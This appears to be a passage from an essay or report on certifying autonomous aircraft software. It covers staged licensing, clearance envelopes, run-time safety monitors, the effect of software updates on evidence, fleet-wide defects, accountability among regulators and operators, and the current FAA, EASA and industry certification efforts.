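In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) make a similar proposal and compare it to the staged approval of drugs. Regulators would approve a system for particular uses in particular contexts, and revise these approvals as they learn more. Testing would start in the laboratory, move to closely controlled real conditions, and end with monitored service. In the middle stage, testers would look for conditions in which the system fails.

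One example is a delivery drone that lands on the spot if it loses its signal, while a delivery robot moves around below. City buildings block the signal more often than suburban ones, so the drone is more likely to land on the robot in a city. The regulator could restrict the drone to suburbs, or the designer could make it land on rooftops. A limit on a licence can therefore be temporary, lasting only until the design is changed.

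### The answer key, the grader and the score

Tate and colleagues propose judging the evidence with a "normative oracle", which scores a system's behaviour against a standard of what it should do. It has three parts, which they loosely call the answer key, the grader and the score. For a helicopter landing, the answer key might require firm ground well away from people. The grader would compare the recorded landing with that standard, and the score could be pass/fail or a mark out of ten.

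An oracle can be much easier to write than the agent it tests, because it can score a decision afterwards. Choosing a good path through rough country is hard, but anyone can see that getting stuck was a bad result. An oracle can also be a panel of experts, which makes it useful for assessing skills that are hard to put into words.

Scoring results alone can reward luck, however. A gust might blow a drone clear of a tree it never noticed. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, therefore wants testers to measure the system's reasoning as well. If a drone hits a tree, they should be able to tell whether it failed to see the tree, failed to recognise it, didn't treat trees as impassable, planned the wrong path, or hit the tree to avoid something worse. With a BDI agent, an analyst could distinguish the last three by reading its beliefs and plans. The first two happen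 in the sensor software, which has to be instrumented separately.

### Freedom inside an envelope

Costello and Xu (2020), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, apply limits to a single decision, where a helicopter should land. The agent may choose any site inside a "clearance envelope" based on the pilots' landing checklist. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* gives these limits for an H-60 helicopter:

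| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| Size | A circle 75 feet across |
| Slope | 5 degrees forward or aft, 2 degrees to either side |
| Obstructions | Nothing in the circle that would hinder a safe landing |
| Wind | Headwind of 2 to 20 knots, crosswind under 5 knots |
| Power | At least 10 per cent to spare until landing |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet |
| Way in | A valid route to a hover near the site |
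| Way out | An escape route back to the starting point |

The agent may land only if the answer to all eight yes-or-no checks is yes, which is one of 256 possible combinations of results. On an empty football field in calm air, many spots would pass, and the certifier doesn't need to predict which one the agent will pick. If a check fails during the approach, the helicopter reverts to a known behaviour and flies the escape route back to the start. It then looks for another site until it has only enough fuel left to return to base.

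Costello showed the checks to four naval commanders authorized to qualify helicopter pilots. All four agreed that the checks would be enough for this task if their assumptions held. One assumption is that the sensors give the agent an adequate picture of the site, and getting that picture was a large part of the difficulty in the UH-1 trial. The obstruction check also doesn't define what would hinder a landing, so someone still has to decide whether an object such as a tumbleweed counts as an obstruction.

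Costello and Xu designed another envelope for refuelling in flight in *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation* (2023). The receiving aircraft has to push a probe into a basket trailing behind the tanker, with an error of less than four inches. The camera search for the basket is limited to a cylinder of five-foot radius around the expected position, so that the system doesn't mistake the tanker's exhaust nozzles for the basket. The tip of the probe must also stay inside a cone that narrows towards the basket, because an error that is acceptable ten feet away is too large at five inches. If the tip leaves the cone, the aircraft slows down and returns to its waiting position behind the basket.

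Costello and Xu would start with a small envelope and enlarge it with experience, eventually to match that of qualified pilots. This would let certifiers concentrate on what the aircraft will not do, since they can't test everything it might do. The design still needs flight tests, which would also set the size of the cone. The researchers acknowledge that they have not yet dealt with emergencies, broken hardware, sensor limitations or cyberattacks.

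### Turning back in time

A run-time monitor can keep the aircraft inside its envelope by handing control to a simpler, verified program when the agent gets close to a limit. *GURU* (2026) traces this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, to work by Sha in 2001.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 5,000 feet and can slow its descent by 32 feet per second every second. If it is descending at v feet per second, it will lose another v²/64 feet before it levels out. At 200 feet per second that is 625 feet, so the monitor must intervene at or above 5,625 feet. At 400 feet per second it must intervene at or above 7,500 feet. A fixed intervention height would be too low for the fast descent or needlessly restrictive for the slow one.

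Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, built a monitor that makes this kind of calculation continuously, and tested it on a modified F-16 fighter. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, and finds the smallest safety margin along the way:

margin(x) = min h(φ(θ, x)), for θ from 0 to T

Here x is the aircraft's current state, φ(θ, x) is its predicted state after θ seconds of the manoeuvre, and h measures how far the aircraft is inside the limits. The full version also requires the aircraft to finish within T seconds in a condition it can hold safely, such as level flight. As the margin shrinks, the monitor blends in more of the backup commands until they fully replace the pilot's.

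In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the monitor kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, position and g-force, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The tests show little about the commands an AI agent might give, because the monitor was supervising a human. But it works from the commands and the aircraft's motion whether a human or an AI is flying, so the result is encouraging for limits that engineers can express as numbers.

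### Checking the monitor

A monitor lets a regulator accept less evidence about the complicated software, but the regulator then needs strong evidence about the monitor itself. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) puts the monitor at the second-highest of aviation's five assurance levels and the software that coordinates the swarm at the second-lowest. To keep hazardous failures below one in ten million flight hours, the monitor's coverage must exceed 99.91 per cent.

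If coverage means the share of dangerous failures that the monitor catches, the monitor can miss up to 9 in 10,000. By a simplified calculation, the swarm software could then fail dangerously once every 9,000 hours and still meet the target. But this calculation holds only if the same fault can't make both programs fail. If the agent and the monitor use the same faulty altimeter, the monitor may not detect the error.

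At its Langley research centre, NASA has flown drones with monitors that warn of dangerous mode changes before they happen, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. According to *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), the evidence that these monitors were safe to fly included a proof that the generated code was correct, and tests showing that it would not crash or use too much time or memory.

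A monitor that corrects faults can also hide them. Tate and colleagues give an example from the Boeing 787, whose developers built a test for misaligned transponder data into the routine that handled the error. They set no standard for the new routine and didn't monitor it during testing, so they didn't know how often the data was misaligned or how long the system took to recover. An assessor should therefore ask for a record of every intervention, including the successful ones.

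### Aircraft that recheck themselves

An aircraft can also change after its examination, through wear, damage or repair. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the aircraft should keep checking whether it is still within the bounds of its original certification. If it has left those bounds, or is about to, it should notice and stop the problem from getting worse, but it isn't expected to certify itself again.

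The agent would have a "safety model", which records the assumptions behind the certificate, and a "self model", which describes how each component should behave. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty and rely on others. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong readings is harder to detect.

In their main example, an unmanned aircraft must send its status to the operator at least once a second:

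□◇≤1 send(flightStatus, user)

The self model defines a working antenna as one that can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, the agent stores the belief that the antenna isn't working, and a monitor concludes that the aircraft can't send. That doesn't follow, because the antenna may have lost only its ability to receive. Fisher and colleagues have the agent consider this possibility next. If the aircraft can't send, the agent may find another way to continue safely or, in the worst case, make an emergency landing.

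After a repair or reconfiguration, they would verify the system again with the new component's specification. This is a good way to catch changes that the models describe, but it is less likely to catch one that nobody thought to model, such as a crane that appears on a delivery route overnight.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

Tate and colleagues point out that changing a licensed design takes a "double effort", first to make the change and then to license the result. How much evidence survives depends on which part changed. For an aircraft built like the Liverpool group's, it might work out like this:

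| Evidence | The agent's plans change | A sensor's software changes |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas for the rules | Keep | Keep |
| Model check of the agent | Run again | Keep, if the environment model still covers the sensor's reports |
| Measurements of the sensor | Keep | Repeat |
| Flights of the whole aircraft | Repeat a selection | Repeat a selection |
| Accident record | Counts for less | Counts for less |

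The crash of an Amazon MK30 delivery drone in Oregon in December 2024 shows the danger in the last column. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the US accident investigators' record, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update. DroneXL's *Why Amazon MK30 Drones Crashed* (2025) reports that the update had made the drone's laser altimeter more susceptible to rain. In light rain, the software misread the altitude and shut down the propellers in the air.

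A BDI agent could pass the same model check before and after such an update, since only its belief that it had landed would be wrong.

The previous model, the MK27, also had two metal switches that the ground pushed in on landing. According to an anonymous source in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), two of the three sensors had to indicate a landing before the drone registered one. Under that rule, a false altimeter reading alone would not have stopped the propellers. Once engineers removed the switches, the MK27's safe landings were much weaker evidence that its successor would land safely.

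Frequent updates also keep a fleet from building up a long record. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year. A year without an accident would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, an accident rate above one in a million hours. If the software changes every month and the count starts again each time, a month without an accident would rule out only a rate above about one in 83,000 hours. An assessor can carry over some of the old record, but has to argue that the change didn't affect whatever made the aircraft safe.

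Slow relicensing also keeps known faults in service longer. *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems*, an opinion piece in Vertical, observes that software won't repeat a mistake once it is fixed, but that this helps only if regulators can certify the fix efficiently. This is easier for small agents with automated checks, since rerunning a model check is much cheaper than repeating a year of flights.

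If a system updates itself by learning in service, Tate and colleagues would retest it periodically, after particular events, or both, and adjust its permissions based on the results. If it had become less dependable, the operator might be able to reset it to the version that first entered service.

Periodic renewal can make sense even if the agent hasn't been updated. The US Navy recertifies the automatic landing system on its aircraft carriers every 24 months. Testers have to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average touchdown point of the arresting hook is within 15 feet of the target. They may also have to do a full certification after a ship's overhaul, or before a new type of aircraft uses the system. An agent that depends on ageing sensors could be recertified on a similar schedule.

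### One examination and one defect for the whole fleet

Examining one copy of a program covers the software in every aircraft that runs it, although each aircraft's sensors still need checking. This takes far less work than testing thousands of pilots, but any software weakness the examiner misses will be in every aircraft. Suppose each of 1,000 pilots independently has a 1 per cent chance of a serious weakness that the examiner missed. About ten will have one, and there is practically no chance that they all will. If a program running on 1,000 aircraft has the same 1 per cent chance, there is a 99 per cent chance that no aircraft has such a weakness and a 1 per cent chance that they all do.

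In November 2025, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls of its A320 family. EASA (2026), the European aviation safety regulator, attributes the susceptibility to a software update in an onboard computer and says the problem appeared on a JetBlue flight on 30 October. Less than a month after that flight, EASA issued an emergency directive on the shared defect. The directive affected around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025).

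For many of the aircraft, the remedy was essentially to reverse the update, which took a few hours at most. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive, identifies the affected version as L104 and accepts the earlier L103+. Aircraft with an unaffected computer kept flying. The computer involved doesn't make a pilot's decisions, but a regulator could respond to a defective agent in the same way, provided operators know which version each aircraft runs and keep an approved earlier one ready.

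Copies of an agent can also repeat an error before anyone has time to react. On 1 October 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone hit a crane in Arizona that workers had put up that morning. Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the operator was still assessing the damage when a second MK30 hit the crane. Two human pilots might have made the same mistake, but they would at least have differed in eyesight and habits. A connected fleet could do better than two pilots or unconnected copies if the first collision automatically closed the route to the other aircraft.

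*GURU* notes that in the nuclear industry, the main concern of this kind is software faults common to every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. An airline could run two independently written agents, so that a defect in one would ground only part of its fleet. But it would have to pay for two examinations, and both agents could still share a mistake if their programmers worked from the same faulty formula.

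### Grounds for suspension

A suspension should cover everything that shares the problem. A damaged sensor or an unapproved version of the software is a reason to ground that aircraft. If the airspace has changed in ways the environment model doesn't cover, the regulator could withdraw permission for that area. A dangerous defect in the agent's code is a reason to suspend every aircraft that runs it. When nobody knows the cause of a serious failure, it seems safest to assume that other copies of the agent have the same fault until somebody shows otherwise.

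Tate and colleagues also suggest that the operator recall a system if its decisions increasingly differ from those its oracle rates as good, even if there has been no crash.

A rising rate of interventions by the run-time monitor should count against the licence, but a single intervention shouldn't, since intervening is the monitor's job. Suppose the monitor stepped in on one flight in 100 during the tests, and then on ten of the first 200 flights in service. At the test rate, the expected number would be two, and chance alone would produce ten or more only about one time in 20,000. Either the agent has changed or it is flying in conditions that the tests didn't represent. A regulator could set a threshold for this rate in advance, so that the company doesn't have to decide under commercial pressure whether the rate is too high.

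### Whether narrow limits avoid the question of judgment

One could object that restricting the licence avoids the hardest part of replacing a pilot, because almost any program could look competent under enough restrictions. An agent that lands only on flat, empty ground in light wind, and turns back whenever a check fails, has never had to show good judgment.

Regulators also restrict human pilots' licences. A pilot without an instrument rating may fly only in visual conditions, and people don't generally see this limit as a way of avoiding the question of flying in cloud. An agent with a restricted licence can also be useful. For example, a drone could deliver medicine only on calm days, and its flights would provide evidence for a wider licence.

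But a pilot who unexpectedly flies into cloud can still draw on training and common sense, while an agent outside its envelope has only the fallback its designers gave it. Turning back is a good fallback for a refuelling aircraft with a clear waiting position behind it, but a poor one for a helicopter that is short of fuel when fog has closed its base.

The agent also has to recognise when it has reached a limit. This is easy for altitude and fairly easy for wind. A limit on obstructions is harder, because an agent that can't distinguish a harmless bush from a dangerous one can't reliably tell whether it is within the limit. Narrow limits therefore work best where instruments can measure the boundary and the aircraft has a safe way back from it. A regulator could license an agent for such flights now without settling whether it has a pilot's judgment. For other flights, the applicant would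 have to show that the agent can recognise trouble and cope with it when turning back isn't safe.

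## Who is responsible, and what regulators accept today

A pilot's licence shows that someone can fly and gives the regulator a person to hold responsible. In the US, the FAA can ask a licensed pilot to explain a decision, fine them, or stop them from flying. It can't usefully do any of this to a program. No aviation authority appears to license software as a pilot. Authorities approve the software as part of the aircraft, and a person or company is responsible for the flight.

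### The FAA's case against personification

The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* lists seven guiding principles, one of which is "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human." The FAA planned to update the roadmap periodically, but no second version seems to have replaced it, so the principle probably still stands.

One reason for the principle is that talking about software as if it were a person makes it less clear who has to answer for a failure. The FAA argues that when automation takes over people's work, responsibility moves from the human operator to the system's designer, who must set out which duties stay with people and which requirements the system has to meet. In the FAA's view, AI may have some control over a flight function but is never accountable, and its designer and maintainer are responsible unless the law says otherwise.

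The FAA also argues that software malfunctions differently from a person. Pilots need to know how their automation works and how it can fail, and they may misjudge both if they think of it as a colleague they can reason with. The FAA therefore holds that AI can't be a copilot, though it can do an autopilot's work and change the crew's duties. Halldale's *Sorry, Siri. Apologies, Alexa. You Cannot Be a Virtual Co-Pilot* quotes Avinash Pinto of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, making the same two points at a meeting with the FAA in July 2024.

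The Amazon drone that misread its altitude in light rain is good evidence for the point about malfunctions. It shut down its propellers in the air, which no human pilot would do in those conditions. A crew or an examiner who expected human mistakes would not have been looking for this failure.

The point about responsibility is a less convincing argument against licensing software, because a licence wouldn't have to excuse anyone. The law could require the manufacturer to hold the licence and answer for whatever the software did. But a US manufacturer that holds an aircraft's type certificate already has to report certain failures and correct unsafe designs, so the licence would seem to add little beyond calling the software a "pilot". That name could encourage people to expect a pilot's common sense from it.

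### A list of requirements or a legal status

An assessor can use the comparison with a pilot to derive requirements, by looking at what a licensed pilot has to do, writing down what the software must do instead, and checking that it does. The comparison can also be a claim about legal status, namely that the software holds the licence and takes on the pilot's duties.

The FAA argues mainly against giving the software a pilot's legal status. It says little against using the licence as a source of requirements, and seems to need something similar itself, because a designer can't divide duties between people and systems without first listing what the pilot does. Webster and colleagues proposed model checking as evidence for certifying the aircraft, which doesn't require the software to have a pilot's legal status.

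However, the point about malfunctions weakens the claim of human equivalence, because a list drawn only from the pilot's duties will leave out some of the ways programs fail. For example, it would have left out the old fuel reading in the Executive's memory.

The FAA avoids human-centric language, but a BDI agent is described as having "beliefs" and "intentions". Renaming every belief a "stored statement" wouldn't change the result of checking any formula. The words could still mislead a remote pilot, who may read that the agent "believes" it has landed and expect it to notice the ground 200 feet below and change its mind. The agent will correct the belief only if a programmer has written a plan for doing so.

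### Disagreement with the principle

Some of the published disagreement shows in the vocabulary other organisations use. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society, compares an autonomous aircraft to an army in *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025). The program that selects the mission's goals is like a general, the program that plans the route is like a lieutenant, and the control software that follows the route is like a private. These roles match the Liverpool design's Executive, Planner and flight control system, respectively.

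AIAA's comparison to a general clearly explains how the layers divide the work, but it also illustrates the FAA's worry. The general "is responsible for the decisions and actions of a large group", and a reader could easily assume the same of the program. AIAA does add that a human operator delegates authority to the program and sets its bounds.

A more substantial criticism is that treating the software as a computer doesn't settle how to assure the work a pilot would otherwise do. The FAA wants to use existing rules wherever they are adequate, and those rules require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. But AIAA points out that today's aerospace systems largely rely on people to handle complex failures that the designers didn't foresee. After an accident, the industry improves pilot training, adds design requirements, or does both, but only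 the design requirements remain as an option when software replaces the pilot.

The FAA would presumably reply that the designer must then state what the aircraft should do in such failures and show that it does so. That gives the duty to the right party but doesn't make it easier to carry out, because nobody can list every situation that calls for airmanship. This is as true for a computer as for an artificial pilot.

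The FAA's roadmap also leaves out the ethical use of AI, except where it affects safety. Halldale contrasts this with EASA, the European regulator, which refers to ethics repeatedly. Safety and ethics are hard to separate for an agent that ranks harms. Deciding whether to hit the runway lights or turn towards a member of staff involves both, so the FAA would probably have to consider the agent's ranking anyway.

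### Whether the designer, the operator or the pilot should answer

In ASTM's *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a committee of the standards body ASTM International separates three ideas that people often merge:

- **Authority** is the power to give orders or make decisions.
- **Responsibility** is the duty to carry an assigned task through to a successful end.
- **Accountability** is the obligation to answer for an action.

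Under these definitions, people can delegate authority and responsibility to automation, but only a human or a human organisation can be accountable. The FAA would object to calling software responsible, but it agrees that software can't be accountable.

The FAA stresses the designer's responsibility, whereas ASTM thinks it logical for the operator to remain accountable. The operator is the airline or other organisation that runs the flight, and US rules give it "operational control", the authority to start, conduct and end a flight. The ASTM committee compares automation to maintenance. An airline can pay another company to overhaul an engine, but it must still make sure the work was done properly.

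The comparison holds only if the operator can check the work. An airline can audit a repair shop and inspect the engine, but it may not know why a manufacturer's program rejected a route. ASTM therefore wants automation that operators can understand, oversee and configure to follow their own procedures. A BDI agent does well on understanding, because the operator could read the plan and the beliefs that led to a decision.

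Configuration is harder to combine with model checking. If an airline could rewrite the agent's plans, the manufacturer's check would no longer apply to the program in the air. One solution would be to let airlines change only certain settings and to have the checker try every allowed value. If an airline could choose a fuel reserve of 30 to 60 minutes, in whole minutes, there would be 31 values to check.

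Where several organisations are involved, it seems fairest to start with whoever controlled the thing that failed:

| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps and uses an old fuel reading | The manufacturer |
| A formula misstates a rule, so a faulty agent passes its check | The manufacturer; the regulator should explain why it accepted the formula |
| The airline chooses too small a fuel reserve from the permitted range | The airline |
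| A repair shop fits a sensor badly | The airline, which can then pursue the shop |
| A remote pilot ignores a clear warning | The remote pilot |
| A warning reaches the remote pilot too late to act on | The manufacturer or the airline, depending on the cause |

The last row matters because keeping a human in charge can leave a person accountable for something they couldn't prevent. ASTM expects one person to be able to oversee many aircraft at once, stepping in only when the automation can't handle a situation. As an invented example, suppose a remote pilot oversees 20 aircraft and each independently needs attention 1 per cent of the time. Two or more will need attention at the same time for about one minute per hour. If the pilot attends to one aircraft and another crashes, blaming the pilot will not make the system safer. The company that chose 20 aircraft should have to justify the number.

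### Who may break a rule

In the US, as ASTM notes, only the pilot in command may depart from the rules in flight during an emergency. Even the airline does not have this authority. An agent that broke a rule by turning left to avoid a collision would therefore need a human pilot in command to have authorised the turn, or a change in the law.

The committee suggests that an operator might write such actions down in advance and have the regulator approve them as procedures. This would work for the left turn in the Liverpool study, because the operator can describe it beforehand. Once approved, the turn would no longer be an improvised departure from the rules.

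It would not have worked for the Qantas crew, who had to reject procedures because of damage nobody had described. Either a person would have to be available to make such decisions, or the law would have to let the operator give the software some general discretion. ASTM asks whether automation should ever have that discretion but does not answer.

The committee is also undecided about licensing. It considers the traditional process inappropriate where automation takes over a human's certified role, and asks, for example, what an eyesight standard means for a system that doesn't use human sight. It recommends standards for functions that only people used to perform. These standards would draw on the requirements for a human licence, but the software would not be licensed.

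### How software gets approved

The existing certification route starts with a safety assessment, in which engineers class each possible failure as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or of no safety effect. The worse the failure, the higher the assurance level for the software, from E (lowest) to A (highest).

The main software standard, DO-178C, sets more objectives at higher levels, with 26 at level D and 71 at level A. They cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and the links between them. A reviewer should be able to trace a requirement to the code that implements it and the evidence that the code works.

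The required assurance level depends on the aircraft as well as the program. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a small drone, even where a failure could cause loss of control. The same decision-making agent might need level A on an airliner, so a manufacturer could get its first approval with much less work by starting with a small aircraft.

DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, explains how formal methods such as model checking can meet some of that standard's objectives. A manufacturer may use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests, but the method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it could be false. A checker that examines only the first thousand steps can't support a claim about the whole flight. The manufacturer must also state and justify its assumptions, which for the Executive would include the environment model. It must still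 run some tests on the actual flight computer, because a proof about a program doesn't show that the hardware will run it properly.

If a manufacturer uses a tool in place of a required manual activity without separately verifying its output, it must qualify the tool under a companion standard, DO-330. The standard has five qualification levels, with level 1 the strictest. A program that generates flight code can put an error into the aircraft, so it may need level 1. A checker such as Agent JPF can only miss an error, so it would normally need level 5, or level 4 if the manufacturer used its results to justify skipping other work on software at assurance level A or B.

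This is less work than it might sound, but qualifying Agent JPF wouldn't be enough. The Java interpreter that runs the Executive's plans and the virtual machine beneath it would presumably fly with the agent, so they would need the same assurance as the rest of the flight software. The manufacturer would also have to show that the agent behaves the same on that virtual machine as on Agent JPF's modified one.

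### Where a model checker's result would enter

A pass from the model checker would mainly support the software verification step, although the work could help at other steps too:

| Step | What model checking could contribute | What else the manufacturer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Runs in which a wrong sensor report leads to a dangerous decision | Estimates of how often the report is wrong and how bad the result would be |
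| Requirements | Exact versions of the rules, and conflicts between them | A review by pilots and lawyers of what the formulas mean |
| Software verification | Evidence that the agent satisfies each formula in the environment model | Tests on the flight computer |
| Tool qualification | Nothing | Evidence that the checker works as its makers say |
| Flight tests | A list of assumptions to measure | Flights of the complete aircraft |

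The FAA and NASA have been exploring a more general way to organise such evidence, based on three "Overarching Properties". *Intent* means the stated function is what people want. *Correctness* means the system performs that function under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means anything the system contains beyond that function causes no unacceptable harm.

Model checking is strong evidence of correctness but little evidence of intent, since a checker can prove a formula that misstates the law. It helps show innocuity only if an analyst has written a formula about the harmful behaviour. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI.

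That challenge is greatest for learned systems. The FAA explains that in conventional development, engineers derive detailed requirements from general ones and can explain each step. Training a neural network breaks this chain, because its thousands of numerical weights don't correspond to particular requirements. A BDI agent can keep the chain intact, so that a reviewer can trace the rule about taxi clearance to a formula and then to the plan that requests clearance.

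An aircraft maker with a hand-written agent could therefore use much of the existing software route without waiting for new AI standards. Any learned component, such as one that classifies a bush as harmless or not, would still need the new methods. In 2024 the FAA thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US government-hosted report on research that ended in September 2024, describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

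### An automated Cessna and its missing certificate

Reliable Robotics, a California company, is automating the Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine cargo plane. Because the Caravan is already certified, the company has applied for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification.

In 2022, the FAA agreed which rules Reliable Robotics' system would have to meet. According to AOPA's *FAA approves path to Reliable Robotics autonomy certification*, the autopilot would stay engaged through taxi, take-off, cruise, landing and braking, with one pilot on board for abnormal procedures. sUAS News' *Reliable Robotics Continues Momentum Towards Certification of its Autonomous Flight System* (2024) reports the company's statement that the FAA accepted its certification plan, which uses existing regulations, in June 2023 and later accepted its means of showing compliance.

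AIN's *FAA Accepts Reliable Robotics' Certification Basis For Pilotless Technology* (2024) gave 2025 as the expected year of approval, but the system was still uncertified on 20 October 2026. Dina (2026), in *Reliable Robotics raises $115M and tops $1bn for self-flying planes*, reported that chief executive Robert Rose expected approval in another 18 to 24 months. That would be between April and October 2028, about three years later than the earlier forecast. Rose said the second stage, which moves the pilot to a ground station, was at least three years away.

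Reliable flew a Caravan with nobody on board in 2023. *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October 2026 demonstration at New Mexico's largest commercial airport, though the FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was aboard. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Joby, a rival, flew its own Caravan 3,199 miles across the US in September 2026 without control inputs from the safety pilot on board. These flights are good evidence of what automation can do in normal conditions, but weak evidence of how it would handle rare emergencies.

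The Albuquerque flights are part of a federal programme that collects data for future certification rules. *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the three-year programme aims to allow some commercial services, such as regional air cargo, before certification. An aircraft carrying paid cargo under this programme has limited permission to operate but is not yet certified.

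Reliable's first product keeps a human pilot on board for abnormal procedures, so the FAA can approve the system largely without deciding whether the software has airmanship. This will be harder in the second stage, when the pilot is remote. If an engine fails just after the remote pilot loses the data link, the software has to choose where to land. Checks of its decisions would be most useful in that situation, as would evidence about landing sites that a model checker can't supply.

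Part of the delay may come from working out the requirements for each new project. The FAA does this through issue papers, documents in which it and the applicant settle how to apply the rules to an unusual design. This approach is flexible, but applicants can't just follow published instructions. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would make the FAA publish a plan to improve the process. Congress was still considering the bill in August 2026.

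### The rules for AI and for aircraft without a pilot on board

EASA is further along than the FAA in writing general rules for AI. It made its first formal proposal in November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the proposal sets out a generic framework and that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply it to each area of aviation. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* link the work to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

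In September 2026, EASA was still working towards specific requirements, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA (2026) described its approach that month as "human-centred, risk-based and life-cycle oriented". It also distinguishes between controlling an aircraft and commanding it. ASTM quotes a 2023 EASA opinion that "a human is always in command". Under that principle, software could not be the pilot in command even if it did all the flying.

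The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. In 2024, the FAA gave no completion date for it. The standard is meant for systems that stop learning before they enter service, so it would suit a trained camera system much better than the Executive's hand-written plans. Once it is finished, manufacturers can use it to show compliance only after a regulator accepts it for that purpose.

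The UK Civil Aviation Authority published a strategy for AI in February 2024. The forum that the Law Commission recommended in 2026 could begin adapting the country's flight rules. For drones, the UK inherited a 2019 EU regulation that already allows for flights in which no remote pilot can intervene. The operator normally has to name a competent remote pilot for each flight. For an autonomous operation, it can instead make sure that each of the pilot's duties is assigned to somebody, but the regulation doesn't make the software the pilot.

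The FAA proposed something similar in August 2025 for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Its existing rule for small drones requires a certificated remote pilot, who must keep the aircraft in view unless the FAA grants a waiver. Under the proposal, known as Part 108, the company would hold the permission to operate. It would appoint an operations supervisor and flight coordinators, who wouldn't need FAA pilot certificates because the drones would fly themselves under simplified supervision. The FAA would rely on approving the aircraft and overseeing the company for much of the safety assurance it now gets from the pilot's licence.

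International flights are more restricted. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty behind ICAO, requires an aircraft to have a country's special permission to fly over it without a pilot. It also requires the pilot of every aircraft on an international flight to have a licence. In 2011 ICAO judged that only remotely piloted aircraft, not fully autonomous ones, could join international civil aviation in the foreseeable future. Since 2022 its standards have included a remote pilot licence, which only a person can hold.

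A manufacturer that wanted to fly the Executive abroad would therefore need approval for the aircraft, a licensed remote pilot, an operator willing to take responsibility for the flight, and the consent of each country on the route.
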